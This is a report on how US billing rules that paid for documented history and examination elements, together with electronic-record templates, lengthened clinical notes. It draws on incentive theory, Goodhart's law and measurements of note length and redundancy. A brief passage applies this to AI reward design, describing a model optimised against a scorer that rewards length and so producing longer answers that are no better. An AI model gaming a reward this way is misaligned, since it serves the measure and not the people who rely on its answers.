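# Note bloat under billing incentives: how paying for documented elements lengthened clinical notes, and what it implies for AI reward design

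## How US billing rules came to count what a doctor writes

Note bloat, the lengthening of clinical notes with repetitive or clinically unhelpful text, is a familiar complaint in American medicine. From the mid-1990s until 2021, a doctor's fee for an office visit in the United States depended partly on how many items of history and examination the note recorded. Notes grew longer and more repetitive over roughly the same period, and many clinicians blame the billing rules. ONC, the federal office that coordinates health information technology, blames both documentation requirements and electronic systems in which "cut and paste" makes long notes easy to produce.

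How much each cause contributed to the growth is harder to determine than the complaint suggests. The answer is also of some interest to developers who train an AI model by rewarding measurable features of its responses. Their position is similar to that of Medicare, the federal insurance program for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, which could not watch the visits it paid for and so based payment partly on something it could check afterwards.

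### The note and the fee

A clinical note is a doctor's record of one encounter with a patient: why the patient came, what the patient reported, what the doctor found and concluded, and what happens next. The *1997 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services*, one of the two rulebooks that matter here, list the uses of the record. Doctors and their colleagues use it to plan treatment and follow the patient over time. Insurers check claims against it, reviewers use it to judge whether the care was appropriate, and researchers and teachers take data from it. It may also serve as a legal document. A note with so many readers would be hard to keep short under any payment system.

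Medicare classes most ordinary consultations as "evaluation and management" (E/M) visits, in which a clinician assesses a patient and decides on care. The doctor bills with a code from CPT, a list that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. Office visits have levels from 1 to 5, and a higher level pays more. For a returning patient in 2018, Medicare paid $74 at level 3, $109 at level 4 and $148 at level 5, according to DecisionHealth's *CMS proposes sweeping changes to E/M payments, documentation requirements*. ONC's *Strategy on Reducing Regulatory and Administrative Burden* (2020) notes that most other insurers also used Medicare's rules for these codes.

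The system dates from 1992, when Medicare began to set doctors' fees by the resources each service takes. According to Green's *HCFA's E/M Documentation Guidelines*, the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which then ran Medicare, asked the American Medical Association to rewrite the visit codes. HCFA then issued documentation guidelines so that it could be certain of paying for the correct level of service. An auditor can check only the claim and the note, not the visit itself. *Evaluation and Management Services* (2017), a guide for doctors from HCFA's successor, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), opens its account of documentation with the auditor's working rule: "If it is not documented, it has not been done."

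### What the guidelines counted

HCFA and the AMA's coding panel brought out a first set of guidelines in November 1994, which everyone calls the 1995 guidelines, and a revised set in 1997. Under both, the level of a visit depended on three "key components": history, examination and medical decision making. (There was one exception. If counseling or coordination of care took up more than half of the visit, the doctor could bill by time.)

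The history began with the chief complaint, which stated why the patient had come. The doctor then earned credit under three headings. The "history of present illness" had eight possible elements: location, quality, severity, duration, timing, context, modifying factors, and associated signs and symptoms. The "review of systems" consisted of questions about fourteen body systems, such as the eyes and the immune system. The "past, family and/or social history" covered the patient's earlier illnesses, relatives' illnesses, and habits and circumstances such as smoking or work.

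CMS illustrated the first of these headings with an earache. "Dull ache in left ear over the past 24 hours" has three elements (location, quality, duration), so it counts as a brief history. If the doctor also writes that the patient went swimming two days ago and that a warm compress and ibuprofen help somewhat, the note has five elements and the history counts as extended.

For the examination, the 1997 guidelines printed lists of items, each marked with a bullet: inspection of the eyelids, palpation of the chest, examination of the thyroid, and so on. The grade of the examination depended on how many bullets the doctor performed and documented. These were the requirements for history and for a general examination:

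| Grade | Present illness | Review of systems | Past, family, social history | Examination (1997) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem focused | 1 to 3 elements | none | none | 1 to 5 bullets |
| Expanded problem focused | 1 to 3 elements | the affected system | none | at least 6 bullets |
| Detailed | at least 4 elements, or the status of 3 chronic conditions | 2 to 9 systems | 1 item | at least 12 bullets across two or more areas, or 2 in each of six areas |
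| Comprehensive | as for detailed | at least 10 systems | 1 item from each of two areas (all three for a new patient) | every bullet in nine areas performed, at least 2 per area documented |

A history had to meet every requirement in its row. An otherwise comprehensive history with nothing about the patient's past, family or social circumstances counted only as "expanded problem focused".

The *1995 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation & Management Services* (1995) had nearly the same table for history but no bullets for the examination. It defined an expanded problem focused examination as a "limited" one of the affected area and other related systems, and a detailed examination as an "extended" one. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) complained that this left doctors wanting definitions of "limited" and "extended". Agencies supplied their own definitions. In *E&M Services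 1995 vs 1997 Guidelines* (2005), Ohio's Bureau of Workers' Compensation (BWC) read both grades as covering two to seven systems, with "more detail" for the detailed examination.

Medical decision making was graded differently, as straightforward, low, moderate or high. The grade depended on the number of diagnoses or treatment options, the amount and complexity of the data reviewed, and the risk to the patient, and a visit had to reach the grade on two of these three measures. The guidelines included a table of clinical examples for risk. Allergic rhinitis and over-the-counter drugs were low risk, while two stable chronic illnesses, or treatment with a prescription drug, were moderate risk. Doctors had to document all this too, but a routine line of normal findings did not raise the grade. Such a line could supply only items of history and examination. In this report, a "counted element"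 is an item of history or examination that counted towards a higher visit level once it was written in the note.

### One runny nose, two notes

For a returning patient, two of the three components were enough. AAPC's *CPT® Code 99213 Details* and *CPT® Code 99214 Details*, reference pages from an association of medical coders, still include the old official wording. Level 3 required at least two of an expanded problem focused history, an expanded problem focused examination, and decision making of low complexity. Level 4 required at least two of a detailed history, a detailed examination, and decision making of moderate complexity.

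Suppose that a patient whom the doctor knows comes in with a runny nose. The doctor diagnoses allergic rhinitis and suggests an antihistamine from the pharmacy shelf. A short note might read:

> Runny nose for five days. No ear or sinus pain. Nasal lining pale and swollen, throat clear, lungs clear. Allergic rhinitis. Over-the-counter loratadine; return if no better in two weeks.

A longer note of the same visit:

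> Runny nose for five days, clear and watery, worst in the mornings, began after mowing the lawn, with sneezing. No fever. No ear or sinus pain. No cough or wheeze. Never smoked. Blood pressure 124/78, pulse 72, temperature 98.2. Looks well. Conjunctivae and lids normal. Outer ears and nose normal. Ear canals and eardrums normal. Nasal lining pale and swollen. Lips, teeth and gums normal. Throat clear. No neck masses. Thyroid normal. Breathing easy. Lungs clear. Allergic rhinitis. Over-the-counter loratadine; return if no better in two weeks.

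Scored under the 1997 guidelines, the two notes come out like this:

| Component | Short note (30 words) | Long note (87 words) |
|---|---|---|
| History | Two elements of present illness, one system: expanded problem focused | Five or more elements, three systems, one social item: detailed |
| Examination | 3 bullets: problem focused | 12 bullets in five areas: detailed |
| Decision making | Low | Low |
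| Level reached | 3 (history and decision making) | 4 (history and examination) |
| Medicare fee in 2018 | $74 | $109 |

The diagnosis, treatment and risk are identical. Decision making stays at low complexity. Even if a reviewer counted a new complaint as "multiple" diagnostic options, the visit would meet only one of the two measures needed for moderate complexity, because it involved no tests and no more than low risk. The history and examination alone raise the visit to level 4, which pays 47% more.

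Doctors learned these thresholds as minimum counts to meet. *99213 vs. 99214* (2018), a tip sheet from the AAFP's practice-management journal, FPM, summarized the detailed history as "4, 2, 1" (four elements of present illness, two systems, and one item of past, family or social history) and offered a "12 bullet point method" for the examination. This was sound advice for following the rules, and without it a doctor who had done the work but left it out of the note would have lost money.

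FPM's *Think 99214 if you see these problems or procedures* (2019) warns that some payers required medical decision making to be one of the two components. With those payers, the long note above would stay at level 3.

The guidelines allowed doctors to write briefly, and no rule paid by the word. "Negative" or "normal" was enough for an unaffected part of the body. After documenting the relevant systems, a doctor could finish a complete review by noting that all others were negative. Doctors did not have to rewrite a review of systems or a family history from an earlier visit if they noted its date and location and any change. The fee rose only at thresholds, so a thirteenth bullet in the long note would have earned nothing extra. A few terse entries, such as "abnormal" and "old records reviewed", did need elaboration. But in general, notes grew longer as a by-product of doctors recording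 more elements to reach a threshold.

The counted elements were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what a payer or designer wants. Medicare wanted to pay for, roughly, the work that the patient's problem required. Proxy gaming means raising the proxy without raising what it stands for, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The long note is a mixed case. Asking a patient with allergies about wheezing is good practice, and the lawn is a useful clue, but it is hard to see what the thyroid exam contributes. All of these earned the same credit, and so would a thyroid exam that the doctor recorded but never performed, unless somebody found out. The guidelines required the doctor to perform each element as well as document it, but the note is evidence only that the doctor documented it.

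### The medical-necessity clause

Medicare officials saw the danger and had a rule against it. In chapter 12, section 30.6.1 of the Medicare Claims Processing Manual, CMS (2020) told the contractors who process its claims that medical necessity is "the overarching criterion for payment". It also told them that billing a higher level when the patient's condition warranted a lower one was not appropriate, and that the volume of documentation "should not be the primary influence" on the level billed. The agency's guide for doctors carried the same warning. The long note probably fails this standard, because a runny nose does not call for a twelve-item examination. A claim at level 4 would then be upcoding, which means billing a higher level than the care given justifies.

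The US system did not pay for counted elements alone, because medical necessity applied "in addition to" the requirements of each code, but doctors still had to meet those requirements. In the same section of the manual, CMS tells contractors to advise doctors that a level 5 visit with a new patient needs a comprehensive history, with a review of all the systems. A contractor could therefore use the medical necessity clause to disallow a level that the elements supported, but a doctor with a difficult case and a sparse note could not use it to claim a higher level. The main exception was billing by time spent on counseling. An honest doctor was still safest recording the elements.

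Counting bullets is also easier than judging medical necessity. Two clerks using the same list will mostly agree on whether a note contains twelve bullets, but deciding whether the patient needed what those bullets describe takes clinical judgment on each claim.

Some Medicare contractors linked excess documentation to overbilling. CGS Medicare's notice *E/M Coding* reports that the contractor's repeated reviews had shown a tendency to "over document" and then bill a higher level than was reasonable and necessary. AAPC reported that another contractor, National Government Services, lowered the codes on a batch of hospital visits and remarked that some providers had billed by the amount of documentation rather than its content. These remarks are evidence that the practice occurred, but not of how common it was, because neither contractor gave a figure and reviewers who look for problem claims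 will find them.

### Why the counting survived

Doctors objected to the counting almost from the start. Green writes that under the 1995 guidelines, the requirements for a complete examination of a single organ system were unclear, reviewers rarely gave credit for one, and specialists could not reach the higher billing levels. The itemized lists in the 1997 guidelines were meant to address these complaints, but many doctors found them far too complicated and feared they would distract from patient care.

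HCFA introduced the new version in October 1997, with a deadline of January 1, 1998, and told its contractors to begin random reviews of claims before payment. *Sneak Preview of the (Revised) Revised E/M Documentation Guidelines* (Backer, 1999) describes what followed. In December HCFA moved the deadline to July 1998, and in April 1998 it postponed the change indefinitely. In June the AMA's House of Delegates, the association's policy-making assembly, voted to oppose any guidelines that required counting. HCFA held that guidelines without some counting would not be effective, and the AMA broke off its work with the agency. In September HCFA agreed to minimize the counting but not to eliminate it. The AMA's trustees, afraid that the profession would lose its say over its own codes, sent their coding panel back to work. The panel's proposals of June 1999 still counted examination items.

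Doctors feared prosecution throughout the dispute. Henry (1998), in *Changes Proposed for the E/M Documentation Guidelines*, describes doctors who expected fraud investigations despite their best efforts to comply. Nancy-Ann Min DeParle, the head of HCFA, wrote to the AMA's president that the agency would not punish honest mistakes. In the same letter, she said that contractors would meanwhile judge each claim by whichever version of the guidelines was "most advantageous to the physician".

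This interim period lasted more than twenty years. HCFA published another draft in June 2000 that mostly counted organ systems instead of single examination items. Green expected a final version in 2002, but the draft never replaced the existing guidelines. In 2017 CMS was still telling doctors to use either the 1995 or the 1997 guidelines for each encounter, though it had allowed one combination of the two since September 2013. History, examination and bullet counts helped determine the billing level for office visits until 2021.

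HCFA had a reason to want countable requirements. Green cites audits by the government's inspector general in which well-intentioned doctors coded identical services as much as two levels apart because they interpreted the definitions differently. At 2018 prices, two levels is the difference between $74 and $148. A vaguer rule would have given doctors fewer elements to document, but also less to rely on when an auditor disagreed with them.

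### Electronic records

With paper records, the doctor had to write or dictate the fifty-seven extra words in the long note about the runny nose, and do the same for every other patient that day. Software removed most of that work.

The federal government paid for much of the change. The HITECH Act of 2009 created incentive payments for doctors and hospitals that adopted certified electronic health records and demonstrated "meaningful use" of them, and it later reduced Medicare payments to those that did not. By 2020 the programs had paid out more than $37 billion, according to ONC. The incentives were meant to improve care and make information easier to exchange, and they did not reward longer notes.

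The new systems had two functions that affect note length. One inserts templated text automatically, such as default findings, medication lists or laboratory results. The other, copy-forward, carries text from an earlier note into a new one. With a template, a doctor can enter the twelve examination findings as normal in one click, then edit the line about the nose. With copy-forward, the doctor can bring in all of last year's family history. The guidelines had let doctors simply refer to that earlier history, but copying it in an electronic record takes no more effort, and the copy looks more complete to an auditor.

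CGS Medicare linked the billing problem to software, saying that word processing, electronic records and formatted note systems made it easy to "carry over" stored information and "fill in" the same text repeatedly. ONC reached a similar view from the clinicians' side. Its 2020 report describes "one size fits all" templates that specialists struggled to fit to their work, and poor design features in the software that were related to the billing guidelines. It advises using copy-and-paste and automatic filling sparingly so that records do not become "overloaded with extraneous information". In the preface, Donald Rucker, then the head of ONC, wrote that he looked forward to a time when the record was no longer a document "to support billing".

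ONC's account is plausible, partly because the government had little to gain from blaming billing rules it wrote or software it subsidized. But the account rests largely on what clinicians, vendors and professional societies told the department in meetings and comment letters, and they had reasons to want the rules relaxed. The timing doesn't separate the effects of the rules from those of the software either. Counting began about fourteen years before HITECH, so for a long time many doctors had the incentive without the tools. After 2009 more and more of them had both, and by 2020 most American doctors used electronic records while the same office-visit rules still applied.

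## What incentive theory predicts about notes

A few years before Medicare's first documentation guidelines came out, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyzed the general problem behind them: a worker has several duties, and the employer can measure only some of them. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the narrow skills on the test. (The article also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test in order to improve her own rating.)

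### One task measured, another not

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention among tasks, and attending to one makes it harder to attend to the others. The employer pays a base sum plus a commission on measured output. The commission raises total effort but also shifts effort away from tasks that earn nothing. For a doctor under the 1995 and 1997 rules, the measured task was recording the elements that the rules counted. The fee did not depend on how well the doctor listened and reasoned, or on whether the next reader could use the note.

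When the employer cannot measure the second task at all, the best commission on the first is

> α = (B₁ − d × B₂) / (1 + rσ²k)

Here B₁ is the value of a little more of the measured work, B₂ is the value of a little more of the unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. The denominator reduces the commission further if the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measure is noisy (σ²), and k reflects how hard it is to draw out more measured work. If a unit of recording is worth 1 and a unit of thinking is worth 3, the commission should fall to zero once each extra unit of recording displaces a third of a unit of thinking. If it displaces more, the payer would do better to penalize recording.

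Their result for a home-remodeling contractor is starker. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and without these the job is worthless. If the contractor can shift attention freely, any bonus for finishing on time draws all of it away from these unmeasured qualities, so the best contract pays a fixed sum. This holds even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. The result assumes that people will do some work willingly without a bonus.

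That seems a fair assumption about doctors. *The effect of internal salary incentives based on insurance payment*, an experiment on physicians' pay, found that patients benefited most under fixed wages and that physicians did not always choose the quantity of care that paid them best, though it studied treatment rather than notes. In 2018, Medicare considered something close to the contractor's fixed sum. CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2019 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) Proposed Rule* proposed a single fee of $93 for a returning patient's visit at any level from 2 to 5, and would generally have required only the documentation for level 2. A flat fee per visit still rewards seeing more patients, but it pays nothing extra for documenting more elements.

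The multitask model depends on tasks competing for attention, so it fits doctors who write notes by hand better than those who use templates. Inserting a block of default findings takes almost no attention. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a worker who can manipulate the performance measure. If the manipulation wastes resources, the employer should weigh that waste against the genuine work the incentive produces. Much of the waste from templated text falls on whoever reads the note later.

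### Which version of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that the adage covers, and all four apply to notes to some extent.

The regressional form requires no change in anyone's behavior. Every imperfect measure contains error, so selecting high scores also selects errors that inflate them. If Medicare pays more for notes with many elements, the money goes partly to doctors with harder cases and partly to doctors who just write a lot. No choice of measure can avoid this entirely. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. A review of five body systems instead of two may well indicate a harder case, but a note that lists all fourteen as normal may only mean the doctor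 used a stock phrase.

The causal form arises when someone changes the measure without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which teaches the students nothing and makes the grades less informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar case in AI. If informative answers tend to be longer, a model that scores answers may learn to reward length, and selecting by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

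In the adversarial form, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the failure. The "normal cobra effect" subtype fits notes best. It is named after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras because British authorities paid for dead ones. In the formal version, the regulator's reward gives the agent a reason to raise a measure, and the agent does so by changing another factor that affects it, one that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the measure. For Medicare, that factor was the effort of producing text, which the guidelines' designers could more or less take for granted until templates removed most of it.

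El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, where over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, where it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur. In a clinical note, a line about the thyroid that everyone skips is merely useless, but fifty such lines may do harm if they hide the one abnormal finding.

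### Three behaviors that look alike

The word "gaming" can blur three things that a doctor might do to reach a higher count, all of which make the note longer.

A doctor may start to record work that was already part of the visit, such as listening to the lungs. This is what Medicare asked for, so it isn't gaming. It may raise the average billed level, but it also makes the proxy more accurate.

Notes can also be padded with findings that are true but irrelevant. A doctor who examines the thyroid of a patient with a runny nose may truthfully record that it is normal, but the next reader learns nothing useful from it.

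Finally, a doctor may record work that wasn't done, such as a thyroid exam, and a colleague may rely on the false record.

Researchers can tell these behaviors apart by observing visits, but not by counting words in notes. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) followed nine emergency medicine residents (licensed doctors still in training) through 180 visits at two teaching hospitals. The residents believed they were in a time-and-motion study. Their notes reported a review of 14 body systems in the median visit, while the audio recordings supported 5. Observers confirmed the physical examination of 53% of the body systems for which the notes described something an observer could have seen.

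Residents nearly always did the examination most relevant to the patient's complaint, and the unsupported text was mostly about examinations that mattered less. Among patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, observers failed to confirm only 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region, but 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose or throat.

This is good evidence that doctors record work they did not do, especially since the method favored the doctors. When a symptom could belong to several systems, the researchers chose whichever made the conversation look more thorough. But the sample is small, and three of the original twelve residents withdrew after learning the study's purpose. The researchers also did not collect billing codes, so they could not test whether residents recorded false findings to get a higher fee or because they forgot to edit the defaults.

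### A small model of padding

A simple calculation can show when padding pays. Suppose a doctor would record e₀ useful elements if left alone, and the next visit level requires T. Padding pays when

> payment gap > cost per element × (T − e₀) + expected audit penalty

The short note for the runny nose in the previous section has six elements: two of present illness, one body system and three examination bullets. To reach level 4 on history and examination, the doctor needs thirteen more, for a total of nineteen (four of present illness, two body systems, one item of past, family or social history, and twelve examination bullets). In 2018, level 4 paid $35 more than level 3.

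The remaining numbers are invented for illustration. The doctor's time is worth $3 a minute. Asking or examining takes 20 seconds per element and typing the result takes another 20, so each element costs $2. A template cuts the typing to 2 seconds, or 10 cents. One padded claim in 200 draws a penalty, which costs the doctor $1,000 in repayments, staff time and worry, so the expected penalty is $5 per padded claim.

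| | Typed text | Templated text |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per element | $2.00 | $1.10 |
| Cost of 13 elements | $26.00 | $14.30 |
| Expected audit penalty | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Gain from padding | $4.00 | $15.70 |
| Gain if the doctor skips the asking and examining | $17.00 | $28.70 |

With typed text, honest padding earns only $4, and it would lose money if each element took fifty seconds instead of forty. Using the template nearly quadruples the gain, although the fee is the same. Recording work that was not done pays more in both columns, because an auditor who sees only the note cannot tell whether the work was done, so the expected penalty stays the same. The model leaves out conscience and the fear of a fraud charge, which presumably restrain many doctors.

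A real template takes less effort to use than the table suggests. One click can insert twelve findings or forty, so the effort hardly depends on how many elements are missing, and the doctor has little reason to stop at the threshold.

The audit penalty is the least certain part of the calculation. For *Improper Payments for Evaluation and Management Services Cost Medicare Billions in 2010*, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) had professional coders compare a random sample of claims with the medical records. They found that 42% of claims were incorrectly coded, some too high and some too low, and 19% lacked documentation. Improper payments came to $6.7 billion, or 21% of what Medicare spent on E/M visits that year. HHS OIG recommended that CMS keep encouraging its contractors to review doctors who consistently billed high levels, but CMS did not agree. So a doctor could reasonably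 expect much improper billing to go unpenalized.

But the coders judged each level by what the record documented, and a sparse note is more likely to fail that kind of review than a padded one. For a doctor whose visit deserved level 4, extra elements therefore reduce the risk of a penalty. The audit term then changes sign, so an honest doctor also has a reason to pad.

### What the billing explanation predicts

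If billing drove the growth, then among visits for similar problems, notes billed at higher levels should be longer, with the extra text in the history and examination. Typed notes should cluster at the billing thresholds, such as the fourth element of the history of present illness, while templated notes should exceed them. Text past the last threshold should earn nothing more. *Addressing Note Bloat* (Genes, Sills and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this last prediction, citing research in which documentation beyond a certain point did not bring in significantly more money.

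This prediction concerns the number of documented elements more than the number of words, since the count can be false or padded without making the note long. In 97 of the 177 notes whose review of systems Berdahl and colleagues analyzed, the doctor claimed credit for fourteen systems in a few words by stating that all other systems were negative.

Notes should also grow when text becomes easier to produce, even if fees stay the same. They should grow most where the useful elements alone would fall short of a billing threshold.

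Notes should be shorter where payment doesn't depend on documented elements. This prediction can be tested by comparing the United States with other countries, or by comparing US visits billed by time with those billed by elements. As an example of a visit billed by time, CMS's claims manual describes a cancer patient who has had all the preliminary tests and comes in to discuss treatment options. The doctor doesn't have to complete a history and examination, so notes of such visits should contain less of both, unless the doctor uses the usual template anyway.

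The last prediction is that notes should shrink when the rule is lifted, but this prediction is weaker than it first appears. Without the $35, each typed element loses the doctor $2, which is a good reason to stop typing them. A templated line, however, costs 10 cents or less to insert, and removing it means spending an afternoon rebuilding the template. The low cost that strengthens the incentive to pad under the rule also weakens the incentive to cut once the rule is gone. An American Medical Association article on note bloat describes templates that still pull in a patient's surgical, family and social history when the complaint is a knee sprain.

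### Rival explanations

Fear of malpractice suits could produce long notes even without billing incentives. A lawsuit can cost far more than $35, and it may depend on what happened at a visit that nobody remembers. The note is then the main evidence, and a lawyer can argue, as an auditor would, that a doctor who did not document an examination did not perform it. However, templates also create legal risks. Genes and colleagues warn of notes that record a "regular rate and rhythm" for a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A doctor who thought only about lawsuits would record the relevant normal findings and the reasons for each decision, and would be wary of default text.

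Quality reporting and other mandates add content that has little to do with visit levels. *How to Teach Good EHR Documentation and Deflate Bloated Chart Notes* (Frayha, 2025) lists insurers, risk managers, malpractice attorneys and quality monitors among the "masters" that an electronic note now serves. Each of them can ask for another item and has little reason to give one up. Medicare's annual wellness visit, which began in 2011, includes a health risk assessment, a list of the patient's current providers, a check for cognitive impairment and a screening schedule for the next five to ten years.

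Patients may also have become more complicated. According to Genes and colleagues, over a third of people older than 65 take five or more medications, and 60% of older adults have at least two chronic conditions. If so, some of the growth in note length is not bloat, because a patient with more problems needs a longer note. Some repetition would also be legitimate, because chronic conditions persist from one visit to the next.

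Convenient tools are a simpler explanation for longer notes, because clinicians can copy material without deciding what to leave out. Genes and colleagues report that 60% to 90% of clinicians use copy-paste, templates or similar functions. They also blame record systems that make patient data hard to find, which leads clinicians to import it into the note to see it in one place. Frayha notes that doctors writing by hand had to select what to include, whereas laboratory results now arrive as a block, with normal values included. Those normal values did not add to the elements counted for billing, which is evidence against billing as the whole explanation.

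Training could help keep notes long. Frayha writes that trainees learn early that "more is more". She cites a trial in which medical students given a class on note writing and a shorter template wrote notes 35% shorter than a control group's. Students don't bill for their notes, so payment cannot directly explain the length, but they may have picked up the habits of teachers who did bill.

These explanations differ in where they place the extra text and in what should have happened after 2021:

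| Explanation | Where the extra text should appear | After counting ends |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | History and examination, near or past payment thresholds | Shrinkage, though little where text is cheap |
| Malpractice fear | Relevant normal findings, warnings and reasons; more in specialties with frequent lawsuits | No change |
| Quality reporting and mandates | Items that a program requires, from the date it starts | No change while the program lasts |
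| Sicker patients | Assessment, plan and medication lists; no growth among equally ill patients | Continued growth |
| Convenient tools | Anything easy to import, in every country that has the tools | No change until the software changes |
| Training habits | Differences by training program and generation, even among doctors on a fixed salary | Slow decline as new doctors replace old ones |

The causes can also combine. A billing rule that no longer exists may still influence a doctor who trained in 2005 and uses a template from 2015, through both habit and software. Long notes after 2021 would therefore rule out only the simplest billing explanation, that doctors recalculate the most profitable length at every visit. Comparing doctors who use the same software under different payment rules would be more informative, if their patients are similar.

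## Measurements of note length and copied text

By 2006, doctors were complaining in medical journals about copied notes, but they had little data on how fast notes were growing. Epic Systems, which makes electronic record systems, estimated that its customers' notes doubled in length between 2009 and 2018, but it did not explain its method. Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) published the first large measurement that other researchers could check, in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*.

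### Counting, matching and tagging

Note length is easier to measure than copied text. Rule and colleagues counted any unbroken string of characters with at least one letter or number as a word, so a blood pressure of 124/78 counts as one word. They reported medians because a few very long notes would inflate an average. But a padded note and a note on a difficult case can have the same word count, so researchers also try to measure how much of the text is new.

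One way is to calculate redundancy, the share of a note's words that also appear, in the same order, in an earlier note on the same patient. Suppose that the patient with the runny nose comes back after two weeks. The note from the first visit was the short one, with 30 words:

> Runny nose for five days. No ear or sinus pain. Nasal lining pale and swollen, throat and lungs clear. Allergic rhinitis. Over-the-counter loratadine; return if no better in two weeks.

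The note from the second visit also has 30 words:

> Runny nose better after three days of loratadine. No ear or sinus pain. Nasal lining pale and swollen, throat clear, lungs clear. Allergic rhinitis. Continue loratadine until end of June.

Sequence alignment lines up the two notes and finds the words that appear in the same order in both, leaving gaps where the notes differ. The matches here are "runny nose", "days", the sixteen words from "No ear" to "rhinitis", and the second "loratadine". Together they make up 20 words out of 30, a redundancy of 67%.

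Other methods ignore short matches. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) counted a word as duplicated only if it belonged to a run of at least ten words that had already appeared in the patient's record. Only the sixteen-word run qualifies, so the same note scores 53%. This method is also more sensitive to small edits than alignment is. If the throat had been red at the second visit, that one changed word would shorten the run to eleven words and lower the score to 37%, while alignment would still give 63%.

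Differences in method probably explain some of the spread in early estimates. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* describes a study that found copied text in 9% of Veterans Affairs progress notes, counting only matches of at least 40 consecutive words. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* (Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad, 2013) cites work by Wrenn and colleagues, who aligned hospital notes line by line and found 54% redundancy in progress notes and 78% in residents' sign-out notes. The 9% is also a share of notes, whereas the 54% and 78% are shares of text.

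None of these methods measures usefulness. In the example, the doctor checked the throat again and found it still clear, so the repeated wording records a new observation. Only a reader can judge whether that observation matters. In *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, researchers compared each hospital note with the previous day's note, then ranked the clinical importance of the copied text on a six-point scale.

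A third approach uses metadata. Epic's software records the source of each character in a note, using twelve categories. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026), a study of intensive-care notes, grouped these categories into copied, templated and direct (typed or dictated). Metadata can identify templated text the first time it appears in a patient's record, when there is no earlier note to match. But if a doctor retypes last month's findings word for word, the text is classified as direct even though it is redundant.

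### Office notes in Oregon, 2009 to 2018

Rule and colleagues drew a random sample of 200,000 patients who had made at least two primary care visits at Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), an academic medical center in Portland. They collected the progress note from every office visit those patients made in 46 specialties between 2009 and 2018. This gave them 2,704,800 notes by 6,228 authors, covering about a third of the center's office visits in those years. OHSU had installed its Epic electronic records system in 2005 and 2006 and used it throughout the study period, so a switch from paper does not explain changes in the notes during that time.

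The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, an increase of 60%. In 2018, a note at the 25th percentile had 399 words, about as many as the median note nine years earlier. Notes grew in every group of specialties, with increases ranging from 50% in primary care to 84% in adult medical specialties.

The researchers measured redundancy using only the 1,052,445 notes whose author had also written the patient's previous note in that specialty, so that each note had a comparable earlier one. Median redundancy rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. The increase was largest in surgical specialties (16.6 percentage points) and smallest in primary care (6.5 points). In 38 of the 46 specialties, the median note in 2018 repeated more than half of its text from the previous one.

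Multiplying the medians gives an estimate of how much of the extra text was repeated. A typical note would have had about 192 repeated words and 209 new ones in 2009, and about 377 repeated words and 265 new ones in 2018. Repetition would then account for about three quarters of the 241 extra words. The estimate is rough because the two medians come from different sets of notes and medians do not strictly multiply. Still, it suggests that doctors were also writing about a quarter more new text per visit.

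Metadata on the source of the text were available only for 2017 and 2018. In 2018, authors typed an average of 29.4% of a note's text and copied 14.7%. The other 55.9% came from templates. The typed share was highest in primary care, at 33.8%, and lowest in adult specialties, at 21.7%.

Templates contributed nearly four times as much text as copying and pasting, though complaints about note bloat often focus on the latter. Even if every copied word came from the patient's previous note, copying could account for only about a quarter of the redundancy. Most of the rest presumably came from templates that inserted the same lines at each visit. Disabling copy and paste would therefore have left most of the repetition in office notes.

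### Higher levels, newer doctors and trainees

Many things changed at OHSU over the decade, including who wrote the notes and how many earlier visits each patient had. Rule and colleagues used statistical models to estimate how each factor related to note length and redundancy when the others were held constant:

| Factor | Note length | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Each later year of the visit | +2.4% | +0.7 points |
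| Each year after 2005 that the author joined OHSU | +1.8% | +0.2 points |
| Author is a resident or fellow (a trainee) | +26.3% | −7.0 points |
| Visit billed at level 4 instead of level 3 | +27.9% | −1.9 points |
| New patient instead of returning patient | +32.2% | −16.7 points |
| Each earlier visit by the patient | +0.1% | +0.04 points |

The billing explanation predicts the gap between levels 3 and 4. The models also accounted for the typical note length of each author and specialty, so the gap is unlikely to arise just because wordy doctors bill more.

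But the prediction was about visits for similar problems, and the models included no measure of diagnosis or severity. Level 4 visits are supposed to be harder, so some gap would exist even without padding. The models also treat each note as a whole, so they cannot show whether the extra text was in the history and examination, where it earned credit, or in the doctor's reasoning about the patient.

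If a level 3 note has 500 words and 55% redundancy, the matching level 4 note would have about 640 words and 53% redundancy, so a little under half of the 140 extra words would be repeated text. That is well below the three quarters estimated for the growth over the decade, which suggests that notes for level 4 visits were longer partly because the doctor had more to report. Some of the new text could still be padding, because if a doctor adds a twelve-item examination that was missing from the previous note, all of it counts as new.

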